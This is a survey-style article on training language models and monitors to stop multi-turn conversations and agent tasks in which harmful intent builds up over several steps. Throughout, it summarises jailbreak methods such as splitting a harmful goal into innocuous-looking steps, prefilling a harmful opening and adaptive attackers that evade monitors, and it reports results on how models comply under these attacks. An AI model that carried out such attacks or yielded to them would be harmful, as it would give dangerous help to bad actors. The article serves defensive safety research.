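# Training language models to stop when a series of steps builds toward harm

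## Why training on single messages leaves a gap

A language model is first trained on enormous amounts of largely unfiltered text, which leaves it able to explain dangerous things and with no particular tendency to withhold them. Developers train it further to answer people, which makes it a chat model. They also add *safety fine-tuning*, which is further training to change how the model handles harmful requests. This works well when someone asks for something harmful in one message, but much less well when they spread the same goal over many messages, or over the many steps of a computer task, each of which looks harmless by itself.

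In such cases, the model misses *accumulating intent*, a harmful purpose that shows only when several requests are read together. A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply. A *trajectory* is everything in a conversation or task up to a given point, including the model's own replies and actions. Training must teach the model to respond to the trajectory and stop before the harm is complete, without turning away the many people whose similar-looking conversations are innocent.

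### How a chat model learns to refuse

Safety fine-tuning usually uses three methods. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the common order as imitation, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. A user who asks how to unlock someone else's phone can serve as an example for all three.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce example replies. Somebody writes a good answer to the phone request, perhaps a short refusal that mentions how owners can prove a phone is theirs, and training adjusts the model until that answer becomes likely. In symbols, it minimises

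$$-\sum_k \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $x$ is the input, $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the example reply, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the reply before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns.

*Preference optimisation* trains on pairs of replies. The developer pairs the refusal with a step-by-step unlocking guide and marks the refusal as better. Training then makes the refusal more likely relative to the guide.

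*Reinforcement learning* trains the model on its own answers, so it needs no example reply. The model writes several answers to the phone request, and each gets a reward, often from a *judge*, a second model that scores whether a reply is harmful or helpful. A refusal might earn 1 and a guide 0. In the version that Hu and colleagues use, training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

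This mathematics applies whether $x$ is one message or fifty. The restriction to single messages comes from the data. Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Speak Out of Turn* that the examples for supervised safety training typically consist of one message and one reply.

### What the model receives at each turn

When a chat model answers the $t$-th message, its input is the whole conversation so far. Leaving out the image that Hu and colleagues' models also take in, their notation for this input is

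$$h_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, u_t)$$

where each $u$ is a user message and each $a$ a reply by the model. The next reply $a_t$ is a sample from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$. So, within one conversation that fits in the model's input, nothing the user has said is out of reach. A failure to notice accumulating intent is a failure to use information that the model has.

Training on isolated requests could produce that failure. If every refusal in the data follows a message that is harmful on its face, the wording of that message is enough to predict when to refuse, and training gives the model no reason to rely on anything else. A last message that only asks for more detail on an earlier point has none of that wording. The model's own replies probably make matters worse, since a run of helpful answers makes another helpful answer the natural continuation. *A Representation Engineering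 Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this from inside the models. In two versions of Llama-3-8B, the internal activity behind the same harmful reply tended to look more benign as the researchers included more of the preceding conversation in the input.

Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the effect of spreading a harmful request over several turns from the effect of wording its pieces more mildly. They broke harmful questions from a standard test set into a few milder ones, then put these to commercial models both over several turns and in a single message. With GPT-4 as the judge, about 38% of GPT-4's multi-turn conversations were rated harmful, against about 10% for the single message. For Gemini Pro, the figures were above 80% and about 22%. The direction was the same for all five models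 tested, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the judge. Llama Guard, a smaller safety classifier, flagged fewer than 9% of the same multi-turn conversations with GPT-4. The results are also limited to models from early 2024.

### Shallow alignment

A second weakness is that safety training can change the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its output, just enough to produce an opening such as "I cannot". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call such alignment *shallow* in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

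Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers made each reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure dropped to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A few words of apology had nearly the same effect as safety training, because text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to comply. The researchers then compared the models with and without safety training token by token on harmful answers. The two versions differed strongly at the first few positions and much less after that. As a result, when the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models went on to give harmful content in more than half of cases, up from nearly none.

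Qi and colleagues explain why ordinary training would lead to this. People who write example replies do not start by helping and then switch to a refusal, so supervised fine-tuning never shows the model how to recover. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what would follow one.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, connect this to conversations. They argue that the attacker steers the exchange until a helpful opening is the natural one, so that by the decisive turn the model has stopped refusing before it has written anything harmful. This is plausible, and their tests support part of it. When they forced a model to commit to refusing at the start of its output, the reply was safe every time, which shows how strongly the opening affects the rest. The tests don't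 show that shallow alignment is the main reason models fail in conversations, and Qi and colleagues worked with single requests to two small models. A model with deep alignment in their sense could break off a harmful answer halfway and still fail to detect the harm in the last message of a carefully divided plan.

### Three ways for harm to build up

The gap appears in three situations that call for rather different behaviour, and a result from one may not hold in the others.

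Some users plan something harmful from the start and split it across messages so that no single message gives them away. The model should withhold the missing piece no later than the *closure turn*, the earliest turn at which its reply would give the user enough to do the harm. Current small models are poor at this. On human-written attack conversations, Ma and colleagues found that, before any additional training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replied safely 38% of the time and Qwen3-8B 22%. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test for models that take both images and text, describes a recurring pattern in which models answer the early harmless questions well but don't change their behaviour once the conversation escalates.

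Other users don't hide their purpose or distress, but it emerges only as they talk, and they may not have put it together themselves. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests this situation with nine scenarios, written with three community mental health support workers, in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks and lets slip five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version, all five signs appear together in the 21st message; in the other, they appear one at a time, at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The rest of the user's script is the same. The support workers specified the response they would expect, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside.

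GPT-5.5 met that standard in 59% of conversations when the signs appeared together and in 3% when they appeared separately. Grok 4.3 fell from 41% to 3%, DeepSeek V4 from 39% to 6% and Llama 4 Maverick from 26% to 4%. The two Claude models fell much less, Opus 5 from 97% to 87% and Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%. The support workers' expectations hardly changed between the two versions. The researchers ran the models in June and July 2026 without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and with reasoning switched off, so the products people use may behave differently. The differences between developers suggest that long input does not have to cause a large drop. Peart and colleagues mention differences in the developers' published guidelines as one possible explanation, but say they cannot tell from their data whether it is correct.

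Such results may have a cause other than the model forgetting earlier messages. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations from four countries, examined cases where the user had already disclosed something like an ulcer, an operation or suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT used the disclosure to adapt its tone and content, but its safety behaviour stayed the same, with no added warning or referral. These conversations were riskier than average, so the result is weak evidence of how common the failure is. It shows that a model can use an earlier message for one purpose and ignore it for another.

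The third situation involves an *agent*, a model that acts through tools, such as running code or using a browser, over many steps. The danger is in what the model does, and an action can take effect before anyone has looked at it. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 test tasks that resemble debugging or maintenance work. Each step looks legitimate, but finishing the task requires doing something harmful. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful goals for which the tested model gives real help. It was 73.6% for Qwen3-Coder running inside Claude Code, an agent program that can work with other companies' models, and ranged from 20.4% to 82.9% across all tested combinations of model and agent program.

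Feng and colleagues filtered the tasks by running them with Qwen3-Coder and discarding those that would not execute, which may have raised that model's rate in these figures, though two other models scored higher still. The rate for one unchanged model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, also ranged from 57.8% to 74.7% depending on which agent program ran it, so some of what looks like an effect of training evidently comes from the surrounding software.

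### What happens over fifty replies

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of its models' safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Its example was a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026), Salmani and Lewis measured the decline over much longer conversations than most earlier tests had used. They gave each of three openly available models a simulated user that kept pursuing one harmful goal. The simulated user was a second copy of the same model with different instructions, so both sides were equally capable. One goal concerned specialised medical advice and the other concerned weapons. A fixed classifier, Llama Guard 4,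 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

Their "depth" is the number of messages from both sides after the opening prompt, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 its fifty-first. Up to depth 11, they generated two alternative messages at every turn for each side and explored every branch, repeating this with ten random seeds. Beyond that there were too many branches to explore, so they sampled 2,500 single conversations for each model and goal.

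| Model | Goal | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the fall comes early, starting at about the second reply, and the decline then slows. The conversations continued after the model had given in, so these are rates per reply. The share of conversations with no unsafe replies cannot be higher than the rate in the last column and may be much lower.

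Salmani and Lewis offer some support for the idea that the conversation history itself makes a model's replies worse. Over time, the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe while the model's replies kept getting worse, so the decline cannot be entirely due to the user becoming blunter. But they are cautious about going further. The user may still be pursuing the goal indirectly in messages the classifier rates as safe. Conversation length, the accumulated user messages and the model's own earlier concessions all grow together, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The classifier may also rate a reply as worse because of the conversation around it.

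The study is also limited as evidence about intent that accumulates over a conversation. The simulated user was open about its goal from the first message, and the models usually refused. Their refusals then weakened as the user kept asking. If a user hides the plan, the model has to work out the goal before it can refuse. Training that fixes one of these problems may not fix the other.

### From red-team dialogues to dedicated training

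Zhou and colleagues note that the red-team data of 2022, which recorded deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, already consisted of dialogues, though each kept to a single topic. Their own paper, from February 2024, was among the studies that identified the multi-turn gap as a separate problem. Later that year, Li and colleagues showed that human attackers could use several turns to get past defences that had done well against single-message attacks.

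Researchers then built training data for this purpose. Ma and colleagues class the defences from Ren and colleagues (October 2024) and Rahman and colleagues (2025) as mainly datasets. *MUSE* (September 2025) drew preference pairs from whole attack conversations, including risky middle turns as well as the final failure, and matched each unsafe reply with a safer rewrite.

Guo and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning to this work in 2025. In April 2026, Hu and colleagues used it with an attacker that adapts each new message to the model's latest reply, and in October, Ma and colleagues used it to train a model to state a decision before answering. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that it had trained ChatGPT to pick up warning signs that emerge over the course of a conversation.

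## Deciding where in a sequence the model should stop

To train a model on conversations, someone first has to mark the reply that the model should not have given. A six-turn conversation has six candidates, while a single exchange has only one. The choice affects how much harm gets through and how much *over-refusal* (refusal of harmless requests) the training causes.

### One conversation under three rules

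Developers could have the model stop at the first sign of bad intent, at the closure turn, or only at an openly harmful request. The invented conversation below shows how far apart these points can be. The user wants to find a former partner who has moved away. Next to it is a *matched benign conversation*, a harmless one built to resemble the harmful one in topic, form and length. In that conversation, the user needs to settle a shared debt with a former partner through the courts.

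| Turn | User looking for a former partner | Benign twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says a relationship has ended and the other person has moved away; asks how people deal with unfinished business | The same |
| 2 | Asks what information about a person is generally public | The same |
| 3 | Mentions that the former partner has cut off contact; asks what that might mean | The same |
| 4 | Lists some facts about the former partner's new life; asks for a tidy summary | The same, with the summary meant for a solicitor |
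| 5 | Asks which place best fits the summary | Asks how a court reaches someone whose address is unknown |
| 6 | Says the former partner has told them to stay away; asks for help turning up anyway | Asks how long the court process takes |

If the model stops at the first sign of bad intent, it stops at turn 3. The first user learns nothing useful, but the twin, who sent the same message, is also turned away before reaching the question that matters. Many people mention that a former partner no longer speaks to them, and this rule would wrongly turn away nearly all of them to stop a few.

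If the model waits for an openly harmful request, it stops at turn 6, and the twin gets every answer. But the first user already got the location at turn 5, so the refusal withholds very little. We would expect roughly this behaviour from a model that has learned to refuse only from isolated messages.

The closure turn is turn 5. A model that stops there answers four ordinary questions, withholds the location, and never interrupts the twin. This is the best result of the three, but it is also the hardest to achieve, because the model has to judge the combined effect of all its replies. There is also no margin for error, since stopping one turn late is as bad as not stopping.

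The closure rule does not suit every situation. The conversations with distressed users in Peart and colleagues' scenarios may have no closure turn, because no reply completes a plan. In those conversations, a gentle mention of support makes sense at a point where a refusal would be absurd. How early a model should act depends partly on how much its action would burden an innocent user.

### Systems that stop early

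Several recent systems aim to stop before the closure turn. Most of them use a *monitor*, a separate model that watches the conversation and can block or flag a reply. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, score their monitor by its *detection lead*,

$$\text{Lead} = c - t_{\text{det}}$$

where $t_{\text{det}}$ is the turn of the first alarm and $c$ is the first turn at which most of three safety classifiers rate the model's reply as harmful. They want the lead to be as large as possible while false alarms stay rare. On three test sets, the alarm came 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the harmful reply on average, with false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of benign conversations on matching topics. A newer monitor, *SpecGuard* (2026), detected 97.6% of the attacks in one of these test sets, against 91.8% for SafeDream, at almost the same false-alarm rate.

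The detection lead counts an early alarm as a success. In the example, an alarm at turn 4 would score better than one at turn 5, even though the user has so far asked only for a summary. That is sensible if the false-alarm rate on real traffic is as low as in the tests, but if it is higher, early alarms could interrupt too many harmless conversations. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) raises a similar difficulty, because it presents refusal during the transition to a harmful request as a success. In its example, the transitional question is about how people who harm themselves might justify it. A psychology student or a worried parent could ask the same thing.

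A formal guarantee doesn't remove the trade-off. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, compute a running score for each conversation and halt it when the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, they take a sample of attack conversations in which the last acceptable turn $\tau_*$ is known, and choose the least cautious value that halts enough of them in time. If new attacks resemble the sample, then

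$$P(\tau \le \tau_*) \ge \gamma$$

where $\tau$ is the turn at which the system halts and $\gamma$ is a rate that the developer picks, such as 95%. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a system that halts every conversation before the first reply would also meet this guarantee.

The share of attacks that succeed at a fixed rate of over-refusal is more informative. When the system halted 5% of benign conversations, between 3.4% and 12.5% of machine-generated attacks succeeded. Attacks using messages written by people succeeded 19.8% of the time, or 47.2% when the researchers had instructed the target model to be unusually compliant. The guarantee also failed in some tests where the attacks used strategies missing from the sample.

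### TurnGate and its dataset

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, trained a monitor called TurnGate to find the closure turn. At each turn, the chat model writes a candidate reply, $\tilde a_t$, which the user does not yet see. TurnGate receives the conversation so far, $h_t$, and the candidate, then either passes the candidate or blocks it and ends the conversation.

They write the monitor's input as $x_t = (h_t, \tilde a_t)$, apart from small differences in notation, and define the closure turn for a harmful goal $g$ as

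$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

where $\mathrm{Suff}$ equals 1 if the information in $x_t$ is enough for a capable person to achieve $g$. If that never happens, $t^*$ is infinite.

This definition makes the closure turn depend on the model's replies as well as the user's questions. If the model answers turn 5 of the example with a remark about how little such facts reveal, the user still doesn't have the location and closure has not happened. A monitor that receives only the user's messages cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model gave the location. *THRD* (2026), another multi-turn defence, evaluates each reply after the user has received it and applies the result at the next turn. It cannot block the reply that completes an attack, though it may catch an attack that is still building.

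Shen and colleagues needed conversations with known closure turns, so they ran an automated attacker against GPT-5.2. The attacker starts with a harmful goal in chemistry or cybersecurity, tries several possible next questions, and continues from the most promising reply. When a branch ends in a refusal or a vague answer, it goes back to an earlier point and tries another. After each reply, a judge that is given the goal assesses whether the user now has enough information to achieve it. The search ends at the first turn judged sufficient, which is labeled the closure turn. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checks that the information is sufficient at that turn and insufficient one turn earlier.

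The Multi-Turn Intent Dataset contains 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations, 20 for each of 400 harmful goals and 400 benign questions. The benign questions share technical vocabulary with the harmful goals, and the same automated agent pursues both over several turns. The researchers call the benign conversations *hard negatives* because a monitor that reacts to alarming words will block them.

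One weakness of the labels is that the researchers set $t^*$ to infinity for every conversation that grew from a benign question, without testing whether the replies would be enough for some harmful goal. One of their examples starts with a request to define drug trafficking and ends with a question about blind spots in border enforcement, and passing every turn counts as correct. That may well be right for a sociology student, but it is a judgement about the user's purpose, made without considering the content of the replies.

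The harmful labels are also estimates. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the closure turn can vary with the judge and with what the attacker already knows. In the running example, someone who already knows the region might have enough information after turn 4.

**Training the monitor.** TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that outputs a single token to pass or block each turn. In training, it earns a reward at each turn for passing before closure or blocking at closure. It receives a penalty for passing at closure, blocking anywhere in a benign conversation, or blocking a harmful conversation too early. The penalty for blocking too early can shrink as the block gets closer to the closure turn.

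The researchers give similar partial credit for early blocks when they score the finished monitor. If closure is at turn 5, a block at turn 3 scores 0.6 (3/5) in the linear version, 0.36 in the squared version and 0 in the strict version. A block at turn 6 scores 0 in all three.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on one example per turn, weighted by the size of the reward or penalty at stake. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of stored conversations follows. It gives each decision credit for what comes afterwards, according to

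$$\hat A_t = \hat R_t + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{t+1}$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the normalised reward at turn $t$, $\hat A_t$ is the credit for the decision there, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants that reduce the influence of later turns. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the guarantee above.) A decision to pass therefore gets less credit if the monitor goes on to miss the closure turn.

**Results.** The table shows how TurnGate and some alternatives did on conversations from goals and questions that were absent from training.

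| Monitor | Benign conversations blocked | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at closure | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 37.9% |
| Same base model, trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, given the whole conversation and candidate reply | 17.4% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 78.7% |
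| GPT-5.2, given user messages only | 35.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Labels for individual turns make a large difference. The monitor trained only on labels for whole conversations in effect learned the first-sign rule. It missed very few attacks, but it blocked most of them too early and stopped 39% of the benign conversations.

Reinforcement learning cut the misses by about 20 percentage points. Roughly 13 of those points became early blocks and 7 became blocks at the closure turn, so the training did more to make TurnGate stop conversations than to improve its timing. This is still a gain, because the share of benign conversations blocked hardly changed. But TurnGate blocks one in six of them, though the rate would presumably be lower on ordinary traffic because these conversations are deliberately difficult. The test set is also narrower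 than its size suggests, as its conversations come from about 60 harmful goals and 60 benign questions.

A persistent attacker can still get through. When the automated attacker could react to TurnGate's blocks, it achieved 26% of its goals after one round of five attempts and nearly 68% after five rounds. The best alternative in that test let it achieve about 77%.

Transfer to a new domain is weaker. TurnGate missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity conversations after training only on chemistry, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity itself. When it was trained on cybersecurity and tested on chemistry, misses rose from 11.8% to 41.2% and wrongful blocks from 2.6% to 26.1%. Shen and colleagues call the drop moderate, which seems to understate it, although TurnGate had a better overall score than the untrained monitors.

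It also reduced attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used to produce the training data, and in 10 of 12 harm categories from other test sets. The project page, *TurnGate* (2026), reports reductions of up to 45% for illegal goods and 40% for physical harm. In one test set there was no improvement for malware and hacking, even though half the training data concerned cybersecurity.

### What to do instead of answering

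TurnGate can only pass or block, but a chat model has more choices. It can refuse, answer in part, redirect the user to a safer task, or ask about their purpose. (*TRACE* (2026) trains a model to pick one of three actions after it has inferred the user's intent.)

Refusing at turn 5 of the example protects the former partner and is easy to train. It doesn't help a user with a legitimate reason who happened to ask the wrong question. It may also do little to stop a determined user, who can start a new conversation. The model won't connect the two conversations unless something like a safety summary carries over.

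A partial answer might explain in general terms how such facts can narrow down a location. OpenAI trains its models to give answers of this type, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each reply is

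$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the reply is and $s$ is how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it doesn't help.

In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of replies from the model that could give partial answers as safe, compared with 87% from a model trained to refuse or comply. They found the first model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the second's 30%. This is good evidence that partial answers can help people without an obvious loss of safety. But several partial answers in a conversation can add up to a full one, so the safety score would have to include what earlier replies already revealed.

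High-level answers may also be less safe than they look. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. For the ambiguous versions, a judge rated 58% of high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. Models might have given high-level answers mainly to the riskiest requests, which would make such answers look worse than they are. The judge also disagreed with human raters about the severity of harm in ambiguous cases more than the raters disagreed with one another. Even so, the gap between 58% and 19% is large, and Uppaal and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that an abstract answer to a risky question can still reveal which approach would work.

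This favours redirection in the running example. At turn 5, the model could decline to suggest a place and explain how a solicitor or court can pass on documents without the sender learning the address. That gives a user with a debt what they need without helping a user who wants to turn up at the door. Redirection is harder when the legitimate and harmful purposes need the same information. Privacy was one of the weakest areas in Uppaal and colleagues' tests, both for staying safe across the three versions and for giving useful help with the ambiguous one.

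The remaining option is to ask why the user wants to know. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on this option. The study gave 14 models 398 requests that looked harmful but came from simulated users with harmless purposes. The first reply supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the harmless information the user needed. When the user then clarified the purpose, the range rose to 37.0% to 75.2%. Users who only complained about the refusal got replies that were less useful and no safer.

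Clarification also made the models less careful. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of this increase comes from having more replies that could be harmful. But conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with a helpful answer, so an initial refusal is weak evidence of how the model will respond after an explanation. Asking for clarification is therefore most useful when the answer would change what kind of help the user needs, and it is a poor safeguard if the model will fulfill the original request after any plausible answer.

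### Judging the user's intent or the effect of the reply

These choices reflect a disagreement about what the model should judge. The case for judging intent is that the same information can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. If the model correctly identifies what someone wants, it can stop helping a harmful user early and help everyone else in full. Intent also matters when the requested information is mild. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse a user who has clearly said they want to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

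One argument for judging the reply is that users can hide their intent. Yuan and colleagues compare two requests for the same pyrotechnics calculations. OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned to refuse according to apparent intent, answered the request with neutral technical wording and refused the blunter one, though the answer would have been equally useful to a bad actor in both cases. Under Yuan and colleagues' policy, the model instead considers whether its reply would meaningfully lower the barrier to doing harm, whatever the user's apparent reason.

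The model also can't verify stated intent. Zheng and colleagues' simulated users were honest by design, but a liar could type the same explanations. Under Anthropic's published guidelines, its Claude models generally give people the benefit of the doubt. Claude may still decline if the help would be too harmful should the claim be false, even when the user is telling the truth. Anthropic also says in the guidelines that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe.

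This amounts to choosing one reply for everyone who might send the same conversation. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of them would use the answer to cause harm of size $H$, and that the rest would each gain a benefit $B$. Answering does more harm than good when

$$pH > (1-p)B$$

A stated reason can lower $p$, but only to the extent that honest users give it more often than liars do. It can therefore decide a request where $H$ is small, but should make little difference where $H$ is very large. If redirection already gives honest users most of what they need, a full answer adds little, and even a low $p$ is enough to justify withholding it. This applies to finding someone who has cut off contact, because the harm could be severe and irreversible, and a court can deliver the papers anyway.

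The model still has to judge intent as well as the effect of its replies. The closure turn is defined relative to a goal $g$, so the model has to infer $g$ before it can tell whether its replies are enough to achieve it. For example, a summary of someone's job and surroundings is dangerous only if the goal is to find that person. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) checks intent before the model answers and separately checks whether the finished reply is harmful. In a training set, likewise, each conversation has to give the model enough evidence to infer the goal, and the label has to mark the reply that would achieve it. If the twin had asked the first user's fifth question in the same words, no label could have separated the two users, and the only fair target would be a reply that is acceptable for both.

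## Building the training conversations

Once developers have decided where a model should stop, they need thousands of conversations that show it stopping there. Ordinary chat logs are a poor source, because few users are planning harm and nobody knows for certain which ones are. Researchers therefore produce most of the harmful conversations themselves. They usually choose harmful goals and set some aside for testing, then create conversations that lead to those goals, label the turns, replace harmful replies with safe ones, add harmless conversations, and decide on the proportion of harmful to harmless conversations.

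### Choosing the goals

A goal is a short description of something the model should not help with, and most projects take theirs from public lists. *TRACE*, for instance, takes 200 goals from HarmBench, a widely used test set, and 100 from JailbreakBench, a similar list. It uses 180 of them for training and validation and the other 120 for the final tests.

Developers should divide the goals between the training and test sets before anyone writes a conversation, because one goal can produce dozens of conversations that differ only in wording and setting. If conversations with the same goal appear in both sets, a model can score well on the test just by recognising the goal.

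The settings can leak in the same way. In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) grouped similar malicious questions from a public collection and extracted 1,400 distinct harmful actions. They inserted each action into 40 ready-made stories to make 56,000 conversations, then trained on 11,200 of these and tested on about 5,500 others. But the training conversations covered all 40 stories, so the test contained no new ones. On this test, the attack success rate fell from 19.8% to 1.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 50.2% to 0.1% for the 405B version. These results are weak evidence about how the models would handle new stories.

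### Conversations written by people

People are the most inventive attackers, and the best-known collection of their attacks comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). The researchers commissioned experienced red-teamers to attack models with added defences. Each person had 30 minutes per goal, and if they only partly succeeded, a second person started from scratch. A reviewer checked every apparent success, and a third person tried again if the reviewer rejected it. GPT-4o then did a final check. On HarmBench goals, the red-teamers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-message attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time.

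The resulting dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), has 537 conversations and 2,912 user messages. It is awkward to train on. Li and colleagues removed all the model's replies for safety and legal reasons, along with many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A developer would have to send the messages to a model again to get new replies, and a message that responded to one model's answer may make no sense after another's. MHJ also contains only successful attacks, so it has no examples of a good reply that ended an attack halfway.

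The attacks also don't all involve accumulating intent. The red-teamers assigned each attack to one of seven tactics, and only one tactic uses turns that look harmless separately but add up to a harmful request. Other tactics disguise the text or ask for an unusual output format, and these can succeed even when the model has missed nothing in the earlier conversation.

Writing attacks by hand also takes too long at scale. Successful attacks on HarmBench goals took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence, not counting review. Ma and colleagues use MHJ only for testing, which suits it better.

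### Conversations written by models

Automated generation is far cheaper. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) built SafeMTData with a single attack method, which later papers call ActorAttack. The method approaches a harmful goal through people or things associated with that goal. To save effort, the researchers had the attacking model write both sides of the conversation, assuming that most models would answer the same questions in much the same way. The replies are therefore guesses, and a real target model might have refused earlier or given away more.

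In all 40 *Red Queen* stories, the user claims to be preventing someone else's crime. A model wrote the stories in advance, including the assistant's earlier replies. The 56,000 conversations vary far less than their number suggests, because only the harmful action changes within each story.

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to get more variety in *X-Teaming*. One model plans several approaches to each goal, with different personas and settings. A second model carries out a plan in conversation with a target model, and a third scores each of the target's replies from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance). When the score drops, the system rewrites the latest message. Its plans scored 0.702 for variety, compared with 0.278 for ActorAttack's, where higher means more varied. Rahman and colleagues used the system to build XGuard-Train from 10,000 goals in 13 categories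 of risk. They describe it as 20 times the size of SafeMTData, which implies that the older set has roughly 1,500 conversations. Conversations in both sets average about five turns.

| Dataset | Conversations | Who wrote them | Main weaknesses for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ (2024) | 537 | People | No model replies; successful attacks only; sensitive subjects missing |
| SafeMTData (2024) | About 1,500 | One model playing both sides | One attack method; guessed replies |
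| Red Queen (2024) | 56,000 | A model, from 40 story templates | Only the harmful action varies within a story |
| XGuard-Train (2025) | About 30,000 | Several models working against a target | One attack system; one judge decides what counts as harmful |

Rahman and colleagues compared SafeMTData and XGuard-Train by training the same models on each. Each dataset helped mainly against the attack method that had produced it. With Qwen-2.5-7B, SafeMTData cut ActorAttack's success rate from 21.4% to 8.8%, but X-Teaming's only from 79.2% to 77.4%. XGuard-Train cut X-Teaming's rate to 40.9%, but ActorAttack's only to 18.2%.

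The results for Llama-3.1-8B were more encouraging. XGuard-Train reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 44.0% to 18.9%, and SafeMTData reduced X-Teaming's from 80.5% to 49.1%. But when X-Teaming could use more plans, turns and retries, it succeeded 93.7% of the time against the model trained on SafeMTData and 52.2% against the one trained on XGuard-Train. This comparison probably favours XGuard-Train a little, because Rahman and colleagues had tuned X-Teaming's settings on a model trained on SafeMTData.

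More varied attacks may not make better training data. In a later test, *TRACE* trained Llama-3.1-8B on XGuard-Train and, separately, on the *Red Queen* preference pairs, then ran seven other kinds of attack, including X-Teaming. The attacks succeeded 74.9% of the time on average without any defence, 44.4% after training on XGuard-Train, and 37.5% after training on the *Red Queen* pairs, with their 40 stories.

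The two models differed in training method as well as data, so the data may not be the reason. The *Red Queen* model also refused more often in general. It fully answered only 71.1% of a set of harmless but alarming prompts, compared with 83.3% for the other model. A model that refuses more of everything will also stop more attacks. Even so, it is hard to argue from these results that variety among attacks matters most.

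### Turning one conversation into several examples

A conversation with $T$ turns contains $T$ decisions about whether to answer. *TRACE* makes a separate training example from each of them. In the earlier notation, where $h_t$ is everything up to and including the user's $t$-th message, one conversation becomes

$$(h_1, y_1),\ (h_2, y_2),\ \dots,\ (h_T, y_T)$$

Here $y_t$ is the reply the model should learn to give at turn $t$. It is a safe refusal if the label for that turn is "decline", and the original reply $a_t$ otherwise.

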